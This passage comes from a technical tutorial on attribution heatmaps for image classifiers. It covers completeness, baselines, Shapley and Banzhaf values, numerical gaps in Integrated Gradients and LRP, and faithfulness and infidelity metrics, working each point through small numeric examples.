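where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

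The efficiency axiom, the name for completeness in game theory, states that

Σ φ(i) = v(N) − v(∅).

In any order, each step starts at the score where the previous one ended, so the gains add up to the full set's score minus the empty set's score. Averaging over orders leaves this total unchanged. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula satisfies efficiency and three other axioms: interchangeable features receive equal values, a feature that never changes the score receives 0, and the values of a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sum of their values.

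Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on these values and call the requirement local accuracy:

f(x) = φ(0) + Σ φ(i).

The demand is the same as DeepLIFT's, with the intercept φ(0) moved to the other side. In SHAP, however, φ(0) is the model's average prediction, not its score for one chosen picture. Suppose that each region of the three-region classifier appears independently in half of all pictures. The average dog logit is then 2.5, and the attributions for the full picture are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2. (The paper's formula for linear models prints the bias as the intercept. That would make the parts add up to 2.5 here instead of 4.5, so the intercept has to be the average score.)

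Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a linear model as LIME does, gives infinite weight to the fully masked picture and the unmasked picture. This forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. LIME's weights don't do this, so its attributions may not add up to the total.

For the dog logit of 4.5, the conventions give the following results.

| Convention | Number kept apart | A | B | C | Sum of attributions |
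|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant left with the bias | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP, constant spread equally | 0 | 3.167 | 1.167 | 0.167 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or Shapley values, from the empty picture | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SHAP, from the average over pictures | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The methods in the third row agree because the logit is linear. But if the score is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the entire score increase of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

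DeepLIFT can assign different contributions to the same inputs when two networks compute the same function in different ways. For inputs that are never negative, one network can compute max(0, a − 1 − b) in a single step, while another computes max(0, a − 1), subtracts b and replaces a negative result with 0. With a = 3, b = 1 and a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule assigns 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Both pairs add up to 1, the output of both networks. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it depends only on the function.

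### The baseline decides what is being divided

The choice of baseline can change the map even when the total stays the same. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1), where its value is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs rise together along the path, and Integrated Gradients gives each of them ½. From (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so the attributions are 0 and 1. Both maps are correct for their baselines, the first showing the effect of introducing both inputs and the second showing the effect of introducing x₂ when x₁ is already there.

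In this example, f is exactly 0 at both baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 0), yet the maps differ. A baseline score near 0 therefore settles the total of the attributions but not how much each feature receives. This limits the common advice from Sundararajan and colleagues to choose such a baseline so that the attributions divide up the output itself and the user can ignore the baseline when interpreting them. They partly acknowledge the problem, warning that a picture of a microscope, altered by a tiny, carefully designed amount, can score 0 for "elephant" and still be a poor baseline. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, as a black image does.

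A probability near 0 also differs from the starting point Bach and colleagues use, which is indecision between classes. For the full picture's dog probability, the total to divide is 0.690 when measured from 0, 0.190 when measured from indecision between two classes (0.5), and 0.116 when measured from the empty picture. Without the baseline, readers therefore can't tell what a heatmap's total should be.

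A well-known problem with a black baseline is that black pixels receive no attribution, however much the classifier relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies a blackbird. They list several remedies from other researchers: averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline, using training pictures as baselines, and adding blur or noise.

Each remedy changes what the classifier's score is compared with. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with several baselines, the attributions add up to f(x) minus the baselines' average score. Averaging over black and white baselines allows black pixels to receive attribution, but the total is then relative to an average score rather than the score of a single image.

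Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they chose zeros, the value of the background. For DNA sequences, they used either the usual frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. By the same reasoning, comparing a chest X-ray with a black picture would show how the scan differs from no scan at all, whereas a doctor may want to know how it differs from a healthy chest.

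### An experiment with shifted pixel values

A baseline that consists only of numbers can change its meaning unnoticed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, using the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained a small network on pictures in which black was 0 and white was 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, making black −1 and white 0, and created a second network by adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. The two networks had the same weights, outputs and gradients, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

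The heatmaps for the two networks should arguably have been identical. They were for plain gradients, but they differed for Gradient × Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros.

The score f = 2x + 1, which depends on one pixel x, shows why. After the shift, x runs from −1 to 0, and the same score is written as 2x + 3.

| Pixel | Score | Gradient × Input before | Gradient × Input after |
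|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Before the shift, an input of zero is black, so the white pixel gets credit for being brighter. After the shift, zero is white, so the black pixel gets blame for being darker. Both columns satisfy the difference version of completeness, each with its own baseline. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both networks when its baseline was the darkest value in the data, because that baseline stayed black after the shift.

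Kindermans and colleagues then added patterns instead of a constant, again adjusting the biases so that the network's answers stayed the same. When they added a checkered box to every digit, the box appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for all the baselines they tried, including black. When they added a faint hand-drawn cat instead, the maps showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary, was unaffected.

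They conclude that a reliable method should give the same map whenever such a shift leaves the model's behaviour the same. The baseline could also be at fault. If the user adds the checkered box to the baseline as well, Integrated Gradients returns the original map, because the differences x − x′ and the gradients along the path stay the same. On this reading, the experiment shows that a baseline has to go through the same preprocessing as the picture, which helps only users who know what the preprocessing was. Kindermans and colleagues make a similar point about normalising the data, which would undo these particular shifts but offers no general rule for choosing a reference point.

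### Must the attributions add up to anything?

Defenders of completeness argue that an explanation of a score has to account for all of it. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues treat completeness as one measurable aspect of faithfulness, because it lets the user read the heatmap's sum as the total evidence at the network's output. They require the sum to equal the output only approximately, to leave room for biases. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of attributions. Without it, an attribution of 3 might show only that a feature ranks above one with an attribution of 2.

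Sundararajan and colleagues applied this meaning to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. Bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3%. Such percentages make sense only if all the contributions add up to the score.

The same paper also claimed that any method satisfying completeness and three other axioms must be a path method, the family that includes Integrated Gradients. This claim came from a theorem about sharing a project's costs, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues show that, without a further axiom, the claim fails for neural networks, whose scores can fall as well as rise.

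The main objection is that some useful measures of importance need not add up to the classifier's score. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended Integrated Gradients to neurons inside a network and criticised three rival measures, in part because they lacked completeness. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Leino, Sen and colleagues found this insistence on completeness "difficult to get behind". They distinguish attribution from influence, their term for sensitivity. Their own measure, the average gradient over a chosen set of inputs, is an influence, and they see no reason why its values should add up to the score.

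Influence and attribution are closely related. If the chosen inputs are the points on the straight line from the baseline to the picture, a feature's influence is the integral in the formula for Integrated Gradients. Multiplying that influence by x(i) − x′(i) gives the feature's attribution, and the attributions sum to the difference between the classifier's scores for the picture and the baseline. Leino and colleagues therefore have a good case that completeness is the wrong test for influence, but their case is not a reason to stop requiring it of attributions.

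Their other argument does concern attributions. In game theory, they point out, some power indices, which measure how much influence each voter has on a result, satisfy completeness and others don't. Which index is appropriate depends on how independent the inputs are. The best-known index without the property is the Banzhaf value:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

It averages the same gains as the Shapley value but gives every set S equal weight. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) traces the failure of completeness to these fixed weights.

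A majority vote shows the difference. Let the score be 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature changes the result in two of the four possible combinations of the others, so its Banzhaf value is ½. The three values add up to 1.5, although the score rises only from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are ⅓ each and add up to 1. If the score instead required all three features, the Banzhaf values would be ¼ each and add up to only 0.75.

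In exchange, the Banzhaf value handles grouping better. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) replaces completeness with the requirement that merging two features into one adds no influence. If two of the three voters merge, the new voter decides every vote alone, and its Banzhaf value is 1, the sum of the two voters' separate values of ½. Its Shapley value is also 1, but the two separate Shapley values added up to only ⅔. This matters for pictures because their division into pixels or patches is largely arbitrary, and a Shapley map of patches can differ from a Shapley map of pixels added up within each patch.

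*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) notes that completeness is essential when people share a cost but not when they compare voting power. People use heatmaps for both kinds of task. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness clearly desirable if people use the score as a number and not just to pick the top label. A customer who wants to know how much of an insurance premium comes from each detail in an application needs shares that add up. A developer who only wants to know which region could change the answer from "dog" to "cat" does not need completeness.

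### Methods without a target total

Several common methods are not designed to produce heatmaps that sum to a particular total. Plain gradients, which measure sensitivity, need no baseline, and neither does Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this a limitation because such methods describe only the classifier's behavior close to one input. The advantage is that a badly chosen baseline can't distort the maps, which is why the shift on MNIST left them unchanged.

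Occlusion measures how much the score changes when each part is removed separately, so its values need not add up to the effect of removing all the parts together. In the network that needs only one of two inputs, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so the values add up to 0. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), replacing either input with 0 removes the whole score, so the values add up to 2. In both cases, the score is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline (0, 0).

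Attention maps have a fixed sum, but it is unrelated to the classifier's score. In a transformer, each patch's attention weights over the other patches normally add up to 1 for every picture and class. Sundararajan and colleagues add that attention is only one way an input can affect an output, so an attention map leaves out the others.

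## Checking the total and finding out why it is off

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and Shapley values each have a target total for their attributions, but a program that computes them can miss it. The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and this target. Computing the gap requires summing the attributions and running the classifier at most two more times. The gap's size and sign help locate the fault.

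### Measuring the gap

The user first runs the classifier on the picture x and on the baseline x′, with the same preprocessing and settings as for the heatmap. The next step is to add up the raw attributions, with their signs, over all pixels and colour channels, before anything prepares the map for display. Then

gap = Σ R(i) − [f(x) − f(x′)],

and dividing the gap by the size of f(x) − f(x′) gives the relative gap. For LRP, which divides up the whole score, f(x) replaces the difference in both places.

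Suppose a tool returns attributions of 3.2, 1 and 0 for the three-region classifier's dog logit, with the empty picture as the baseline. The attributions sum to 4.2 and the logit rises by 4 from the baseline, so the gap is +0.2, or 5% of the rise. Someone who compared the sum with the whole logit of 4.5 would get −0.3 and look for missing attribution when there is too much.

The relative gap becomes unstable when the picture's score is close to the baseline's. If two pictures both have a gap of 0.05, but their scores differ from the baseline's by 10 and by 0.01, their relative gaps are 0.5% and 500%. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Causal Integrated Gradients* by dividing the summed sizes of all gaps by the summed sizes of all differences, which gives 1% here. They also plot the individual gaps in the score's own units, which are worth checking because a pooled figure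 can hide a picture whose map is badly off.

In their results, ordinary Integrated Gradients had a pooled gap of less than one part in ten million for a linear regression model. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the only error left is the computer's rounding.

### Too few integration steps

A computer replaces the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum over a limited number of points on the path. Take the score

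f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the function that many networks apply after each layer. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the attribution should be 1.

A five-step sum with left endpoints evaluates the gradient at x = 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the others, so the attribution is 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. With 51 steps, it is 2 × 26/51, or about 1.02. Five steps with right endpoints give 0.8. The sign of the gap therefore depends on the summation rule and on whether the gradient falls or rises along the path.

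*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth score, the size of the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the total. But errors in individual attributions can cancel out in the total. For the score 1 − ReLU(1 − a) + ReLU(b − 1) at a = b = 2, both inputs should receive 1. Five left-endpoint steps give 1.2 to a and 0.8 to b, which add up to the correct total of 2. A safer check is to double the number of steps and see whether the total or any individual attribution changes.

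*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the change in a score among routes through the network and checks both the total and the individual contributions, using the result at 512 steps as a reference. With eight steps, the total was within 1% of the score's change. At 64 steps, the errors of individual routes were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

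The number of steps is a compromise between accuracy and speed. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for a weather-forecasting network, with the average climate as the baseline. For 50 predictions with especially large errors, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the difference from the baseline. Some gaps exceeded 5%, the limit they take from the original paper on Integrated Gradients. They kept four steps as the default in their interactive tool because it is fast, but advise eight for users with a graphics processor.

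For two forecasts during Hurricane Laura, 64 steps recovered 99.99% of the difference. Four steps recovered 99.42% for temperature and 98.8% for precipitation. The maps looked much the same, and only two inputs swapped places in the rankings.

Michiels and colleagues' method has a second source of numerical error. It follows a path along which some inputs depend on others, as genes do, so it must estimate the path's direction as well as the gradient. With 100 steps, its pooled gap on synthetic data was 0.14% to 0.20%, and doubling the steps roughly halved the gap. On real gene data, the median gap was 0.068 in the score's own units, about 20 times that of ordinary Integrated Gradients. Michiels and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to affect their evaluation, which depends only on how the attributions rank the genes.

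More steps do not help if a method gives some parts of the path more weight than others. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that uneven weights generally break completeness. In the example above, doubling the weight of the first half of the path and ignoring the second half gives a total of 2 instead of 1.

### Biases and stabilisers

LRP has no integral to approximate, but it can lose or add relevance at individual neurons. A positive bias takes part of the relevance, as it did for the neuron whose inputs contribute 3 and −2. A negative bias adds relevance. If that neuron's bias were −0.5, its output and relevance would both be 0.5, but its inputs would receive a total of 1.

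A stabiliser is a small number ε that LRP programs add to the denominator of each share, because the shares become enormous when a neuron's output is close to 0:

R(i←j) = z(ij) / (z(j) + ε) · R(j).

Without the bias, the neuron's output and relevance are both 1. With ε = 0.25, its inputs receive 3/1.25 = 2.4 and −2/1.25 = −1.6, which add up to 0.8, so a fifth of the relevance disappears. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) uses ε = 0.25 to reduce noise in heatmaps for a weather model, although it also aims to preserve the total.

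A neuron loses a fraction ε / (z(j) + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 0.25, the loss is 2.4% for an output of 10 and 71% for an output of 0.1. The losses compound from layer to layer, so if every neuron lost a fifth, only 11% of the score would be left after ten layers. The stabiliser must have the same sign as the neuron's output. Adding 0.25 to an output of −0.2 gives a denominator of 0.05, and the shares then add up to −4 times the neuron's relevance.

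Reducing ε until the sum stops changing removes this loss, at the cost of a noisier map. The biases need a separate account. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, provide one for networks built from linear layers and ReLU:

f(x) = Σ x(i) · ∂f/∂x(i) + Σ b(j) · ∂f/∂b(j),

where the second sum runs over all biases in the network. The proof rests on scaling. If someone multiplies every input and every bias by a positive number k, each layer's output grows k-fold, and so does the score. The rate at which the score changes with k, at k = 1, is therefore f(x). By the chain rule, the same rate is also the right-hand side of the formula.

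The first sum is the total of a Gradient × Input map, so the second is exactly what that map leaves out. LRP's basic rule without a stabiliser gives the same map for such a network, so the second sum is also the relevance that the network's biases absorb.

In the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), both 1s are biases. At x = 2, the input receives 0, the outer bias 1 and the inner bias 0. At x = 0.5, they receive 0.5, 1 and −1, which add up to the score of 0.5. Bias terms can cancel each other, so the biases can account for much more than the gap suggests.

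A user who counts only parameters labelled "bias" may still find that the total is off. Batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks, subtracts a stored average from each channel and divides the result by a stored spread. In a trained network, this is the same as multiplying by one constant and adding another. The added constant is also a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

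Defining whatever the gradient leaves out as another bias extends the formula to curved activation functions. The sum is then correct by definition, so it no longer works as a test of the program.

### Skip connections

According to Samek and colleagues, the drawback of propagation methods such as LRP is that someone has to design the backward pass for each kind of layer. Newer architectures contain operations that the early rules were not made for.

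A skip connection carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output. This causes no problem for gradients, since the bias formula still holds for the sum of two networks that satisfy it. LRP has to divide the relevance of the sum between the two branches. If a program sent the full relevance down both, the total would double at every block. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 16 such blocks, so the total could grow 65,536-fold.

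Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide the relevance R according to the size of what the skip connection, s, and the block, m, contributed:

R(s) = R · |s| / (|s| + |m|) and R(m) = R · |m| / (|s| + |m|).

If s = 3, m = −1 and R = 2, splitting R by absolute value gives shares of 1.5 and 0.5. An equal split gives 1 and 1, and LRP's basic rule gives 3 and −1. All three rules preserve the total. Using absolute values prevents very large shares, but it also gives positive relevance to a block that lowered the result.

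Otsuki and colleagues summed the relevance at the picture, the first block and the last block for 100 ImageNet photographs. At all three points, the sum matched the predicted probability. This confirms that the program does what its formulas require, but it does not show that biases played no part in the prediction. In the linear layers, the method divides relevance only among inputs with positive weights, so those inputs also receive any relevance due to the biases.

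### Normalisation and attention

The bias formula fails for transformers because some of their operations, such as multiplication and division, do not scale in proportion to their inputs. At x = 2 and y = 3, the product xy is 6, but Gradient × Input gives 3 × 2 = 6 to x and 2 × 3 = 6 to y, for a total of 12. At x = 6 and y = 2, the quotient x/y is 3, but x receives 3 and y receives −3, for a total of 0.

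Both operations are common in transformers:

- Attention multiplies the numbers that represent each patch by weights that also depend on the picture.
- Gated activation functions multiply a number by a factor that depends on that same number.
- Layer normalisation subtracts the average from the numbers that represent a patch and divides them by their spread. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result unchanged, so Gradient × Input adds up to almost 0.

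*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) corrects the heatmap's total by changing only the backward pass, so the classifier's outputs stay the same. The method treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation, the attention weights and the gates as constants. When two branches with equal roles are multiplied together, each receives half its usual gradient.

They measured the gap on 100 ImageNet pictures for each of seven large vision transformers. FullGrad, Srinivas and Fleuret's method, counts the bias terms. AliLRP and AttnLRP are earlier versions of LRP for transformers.

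| Method | Average gap | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 8.3 | 1.3 to 13.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 6.2 | 4.0 to 8.5 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 2.2 to 38.2 |
| AliLRP | 216.1 | 7.8 to 1,233.1 |
| FullGrad, before the changes | 11.0 | 6.7 to 19.8 |
| FullGrad, after the changes | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

These gaps are in the units of each network's output, and the table doesn't give the scores, so it doesn't show what share of a score was missing. The zeros in the last row follow from the theory, and Mehri and colleagues describe the measurement as a sanity check. The totals behind those zeros include the bias terms, so the zeros do not mean that the pixels alone add up to the score.

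The repair treats the attention weights as constants, so a patch receives no credit for directing attention to another patch, even if the decision depends on that attention.

Some of the changes also matter more than others. On a network called EVA2-S, Mehri and colleagues scored the maps with a test that removes the most important patches first. The score was 71.7 with all the changes (higher is better). It fell to 65.2 without the change to attention and to 49.9 without the change to layer normalisation. Leaving out the biases reopened the gap but lowered the score only to 71.5.

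Layer normalisation also explains why Integrated Gradients can miss its total with 50 steps. A simple stand-in is x / √(x² + 0.0001), which jumps from 0 to almost 1 before x reaches 0.1. On a path from 0 to 2, the correct total is almost 1. Five right-endpoint steps begin at 0.4, miss the jump and give a total below 0.001. Five left-endpoint steps include x = 0, where the gradient is 100, and give about 40. Mehri and colleagues prove that with a zero baseline and a fixed number of right-endpoint steps, the sum for a layer normalisation shrinks to 0 as the small constant under the root does. In a complete transformer, the jump is usually less extreme, because biases keep the internal numbers away from 0 even for an empty picture. Placing more steps near the baseline should help, as should using a baseline that is not all zeros.

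### LRP for newer transformers

The rule used for attention can greatly affect how much relevance is kept. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that AttnLRP's rule, which approximates the softmax inside attention with a linear function, kept 0.29 of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as constants kept 0.82. The remaining loss probably comes from biases and stabilisers, which their rules do not redistribute. On one transformer, AttnLRP's rule had more than twice the error in the total but located the object better, so a user who judged the maps only by whether they covered the object would have chosen it.

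Other transformers, such as Swin, merge neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five such networks without adding new rules, the relevance either fell to exactly 0 in the deep layers or grew several times too large. The maps still located objects well, because a map that sums to 0 still has a highest point.

One cause was a programming fault that produced no error message. The timm library, a popular collection of vision models, has several variants of layer normalisation, and a correction applied to the general type can miss them. Nishankar and colleagues therefore correct each variant separately and stop the program if any normalisation runs without a correction. They also record the ratio of summed relevance to the score at every stage of the network. The ratio should stay at 1, so the stage where it changes contains the fault.

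Relevance can also leak at the position embeddings. A transformer has no built-in representation of where a patch lies, so many models add a position vector to each patch's content vector. If content contributes 3 and position contributes 1 to a number with a relevance of 4, a map that keeps only the content's share loses a quarter of that relevance. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that when the position's share is ignored, the relevance no longer adds up to the score, so they assign that share to the position. The position vectors are the same for every picture, so they act like biases that belong to a known patch. The paper also derives separate rules for models that encode position inside the attention mechanism.

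Their tests on three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT had mixed results. With the positions included, the predictions held up better, by 4.0 points on average, when the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant patches were removed first, the new maps did worse than AttnLRP's in half of the comparisons.

### Display steps

Correct attributions can still produce a heatmap whose colours do not add up to a meaningful total. The margin map of the three-region classifier, which has a total of 0.5, shows how common display steps affect that total.

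| Display step | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute values | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Negative values set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescaling to between 0 and 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 | 1.333 |

Taking absolute values makes the ears, C, look like evidence for "dog". Rescaling gives the body, A, a third of the maximum brightness, although the body has no effect on the margin. Enlarging a map also changes the total, because each value in a 10 × 10 grid appears in about 1,024 pixels of a 320 × 320 picture.

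Some methods include steps that can change the total. The bias terms of Srinivas and Fleuret add up exactly, but their FullGrad heatmap takes absolute values, rescales them and enlarges them before adding up the layers. Bakish and colleagues derive rules that preserve the total but then add up only the positive parts. Otsuki and colleagues sort the final values into eight levels to spread the highlighting more evenly, so the map they display is not the one whose total they checked. These steps may make a map easier to read or improve its results in other tests, but the total has to be calculated from the values before the steps are applied.

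Multiplying all the attributions by a constant to make them sum to the target is worse, because it hides the gap. For the score 1 − ReLU(1 − a) + b at a = b = 2, the correct attributions are 1 for a and 2 for b. Five left-endpoint steps give 1.2 and 2, a total of 3.2 instead of 3. Scaling this down to 3 gives 1.125 and 1.875, which makes the previously correct value for b wrong.

### Symptoms and remedies

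| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gap shrinks as the number of steps grows | Coarse integration | Add steps until the total and the individual attributions settle |
| The gap of a path method barely changes with more steps | Uneven weights along the path, or a jump near the baseline | Use equal weights; place more steps near the baseline or change it |
| Adding the bias terms closes the gap | Biases, including those hidden in batch normalisation | Report their share separately |
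| The LRP sum changes with ε | Stabiliser | Reduce ε and match its sign to the neuron's output |
| The LRP sum doubles at each block | Full relevance sent down both branches of a skip connection | Split the relevance between the branches |
| The sum falls to 0 at a normalisation layer | Gradient through the division | Treat the spread as a constant and check every normalisation layer |
| The sum doubles where two branches multiply | Full credit for both factors | Halve each share or treat one factor as a constant |
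| The LRP sum is off only at the transformer's input | Missing share of the position embeddings | Add it to the patch or report it separately |
| The raw sum is correct but the displayed one is not | Absolute values, clipping, rescaling or enlargement | Keep the raw, signed values and check those |
| The gap is 0 even with very few steps | Attributions rescaled to fit the target | Turn the rescaling off and measure again |

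## How faithfulness to the score is defined

A heatmap's values can add up to the right total and still be wrong. For the three-region classifier's dog logit, a map of A 1.4, B 1.35 and C 1.25 adds up to 4, exactly how much the logit rises from the empty picture to the full one. But the map gives almost a third of the credit to region C, the ears, which is not in the formula for that logit. According to the map, removing C should lower the logit by 1.25, but the logit stays at 4.5.

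Most definitions of faithfulness extend this comparison. If a heatmap's values are contributions, removing a set S of features should lower the score by the sum of those features' attributions. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x without S), where "x without S" is the picture with the features in S set to their baseline values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* separates three choices in such a definition: which altered pictures to compare with the original, how to judge the classifier's response to each, and how to combine these judgements into one number. A catalogue of evaluation methods kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists comparisons of this kind among the most influential in the field.

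### Removing n features at a time

Ancona and colleagues introduced a property called sensitivity-n. A heatmap has it if, for every set S of exactly n features,

Σ R(i) = f(x) − f(x without S),

where the sum runs over the features in S. When n is the number of all features, this is completeness. When n is 1, each attribution must equal the effect of removing that feature alone, as it does in occlusion.

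For a linear score such as the dog logit, one map can satisfy the equation for every n. Ancona and colleagues proved that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion do so only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot express an effect that depends on two features together. For example, if the score is x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), removing either input lowers it by 1, so sensitivity-1 requires attributions of 1 and 1. Removing both also lowers the score by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires the attributions to add up to 1.

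Since exact equality usually can't be achieved, they measured how closely the two sides of the equation correlate. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs. Occlusion did best when few features were removed and got steadily worse as n grew, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the effect of removing large groups. For one handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had a larger effect. The most faithful method therefore depends on whether the user is interested in the effect of a few pixels or many.

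Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned the same idea into a single number, the faithfulness correlation:

corr(Σ R(i), f(x) − f(x without S)),

over random sets S of one fixed size. A value of 1 is the best possible. They leave the baseline to the user and acknowledge that a random sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate.

A correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change it. With sets of equal size, adding a constant to every attribution doesn't change it either, because every predicted change grows by the same amount. The maps (3, 1, 0), (30, 10, 0) and (5, 3, 2) all have a perfect correlation with the dog logit for single-region removals. Their totals are 4, 40 and 10, so a correlation can't replace a check of the total. A correlation is undefined if every removal has the same effect,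 as in the product example, or if there is only one set to remove, as when n covers all features.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed changes other than removal. Let I be the change that someone subtracts from the picture, and let Φ(i) be the map's value for feature i. Then

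infidelity = E[(Σ I(i) Φ(i) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of changes. A perfect map has an infidelity of 0.

In this formula, Φ(i) is a rate, the predicted change in the score per unit of change in the feature. A map of contributions already includes the size of the change, so when features are removed completely, the sum becomes Σ R(i) over those features. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing rates with contributions.

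The user also has to choose the distribution of changes to the picture. The changes can move the whole picture to a baseline, a noisy baseline or one of several baselines, or they can remove parts of it. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because the neighbours of scattered missing pixels still carry most of their information.

This choice determines which map wins. Finding the map with the lowest infidelity amounts to fitting a linear model to the score changes, and several familiar methods turn out to be the solution for particular changes:

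- Occlusion is the best map for removing one feature at a time.
- The gradient is the best map for a vanishingly small change to one feature.
- Shapley values are the best map for removing sets of features with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses.
- Any complete map is perfect if the only change is the jump from the picture to the baseline.

The product x₁ · x₂ again makes this concrete. There are three possible removals, and each of them lowers the score by 1.

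| Map | Infidelity, one input removed | Infidelity, both removed | Infidelity, all three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values (½, ½) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Best linear fit to all three (⅔, ⅔) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

Each map in the table has the lowest infidelity in one column, so an infidelity figure is nearly meaningless without a description of the changes. Sarpong and Commey name this dependence on the choice of changes as the measure's main limitation.

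### One map, two scores

Whether a heatmap is faithful depends as much on which score is used as on which changes are made to the picture. The next table shows the results of testing the dog-logit map of the three-region classifier (A 3, B 1, C 0) by removing one region at a time from the full picture.

| Region removed | Fall predicted by the dog-logit map | Actual fall in the dog logit | Actual fall in the margin | Error against the margin |
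|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the three removals are equally likely, the map has an infidelity of 0 to the dog logit and (9 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 3.08 to the margin. For the margin map (A 0, B 1, C −0.5), these two values are swapped.

A blank map, which gives every region 0, has an infidelity to the margin of 0.42, lower than that of a perfectly faithful map of the dog logit. By this measure, the dog-logit map explains the choice of "dog" over "cat" worse than a blank map does. Its faithfulness correlation with the margin is also low, at 0.14. A claim that a heatmap is faithful therefore needs to specify which score it is faithful to.

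The blank map also helps compare infidelities across scores, because infidelity is in squared units of the score. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so even the blank map has an infidelity of only 0.022 to the dog probability. The Integrated Gradients map of the dog probability has an infidelity of 0.00015 to that probability, compared with the 3.08 above. Its error is 0.7% of the blank map's, while the dog-logit map's error against the margin is more than seven times the blank map's.

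### Definitions that use only the order of features

Many measures discard the attributions once they have sorted the features. Let S(k) be the k features with the highest attributions. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S(k))

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only S(k)).

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top features lowers the score, and a low sufficiency value, because the top features alone nearly preserve it. Deletion and insertion tests measure the score at many values of k instead of one.

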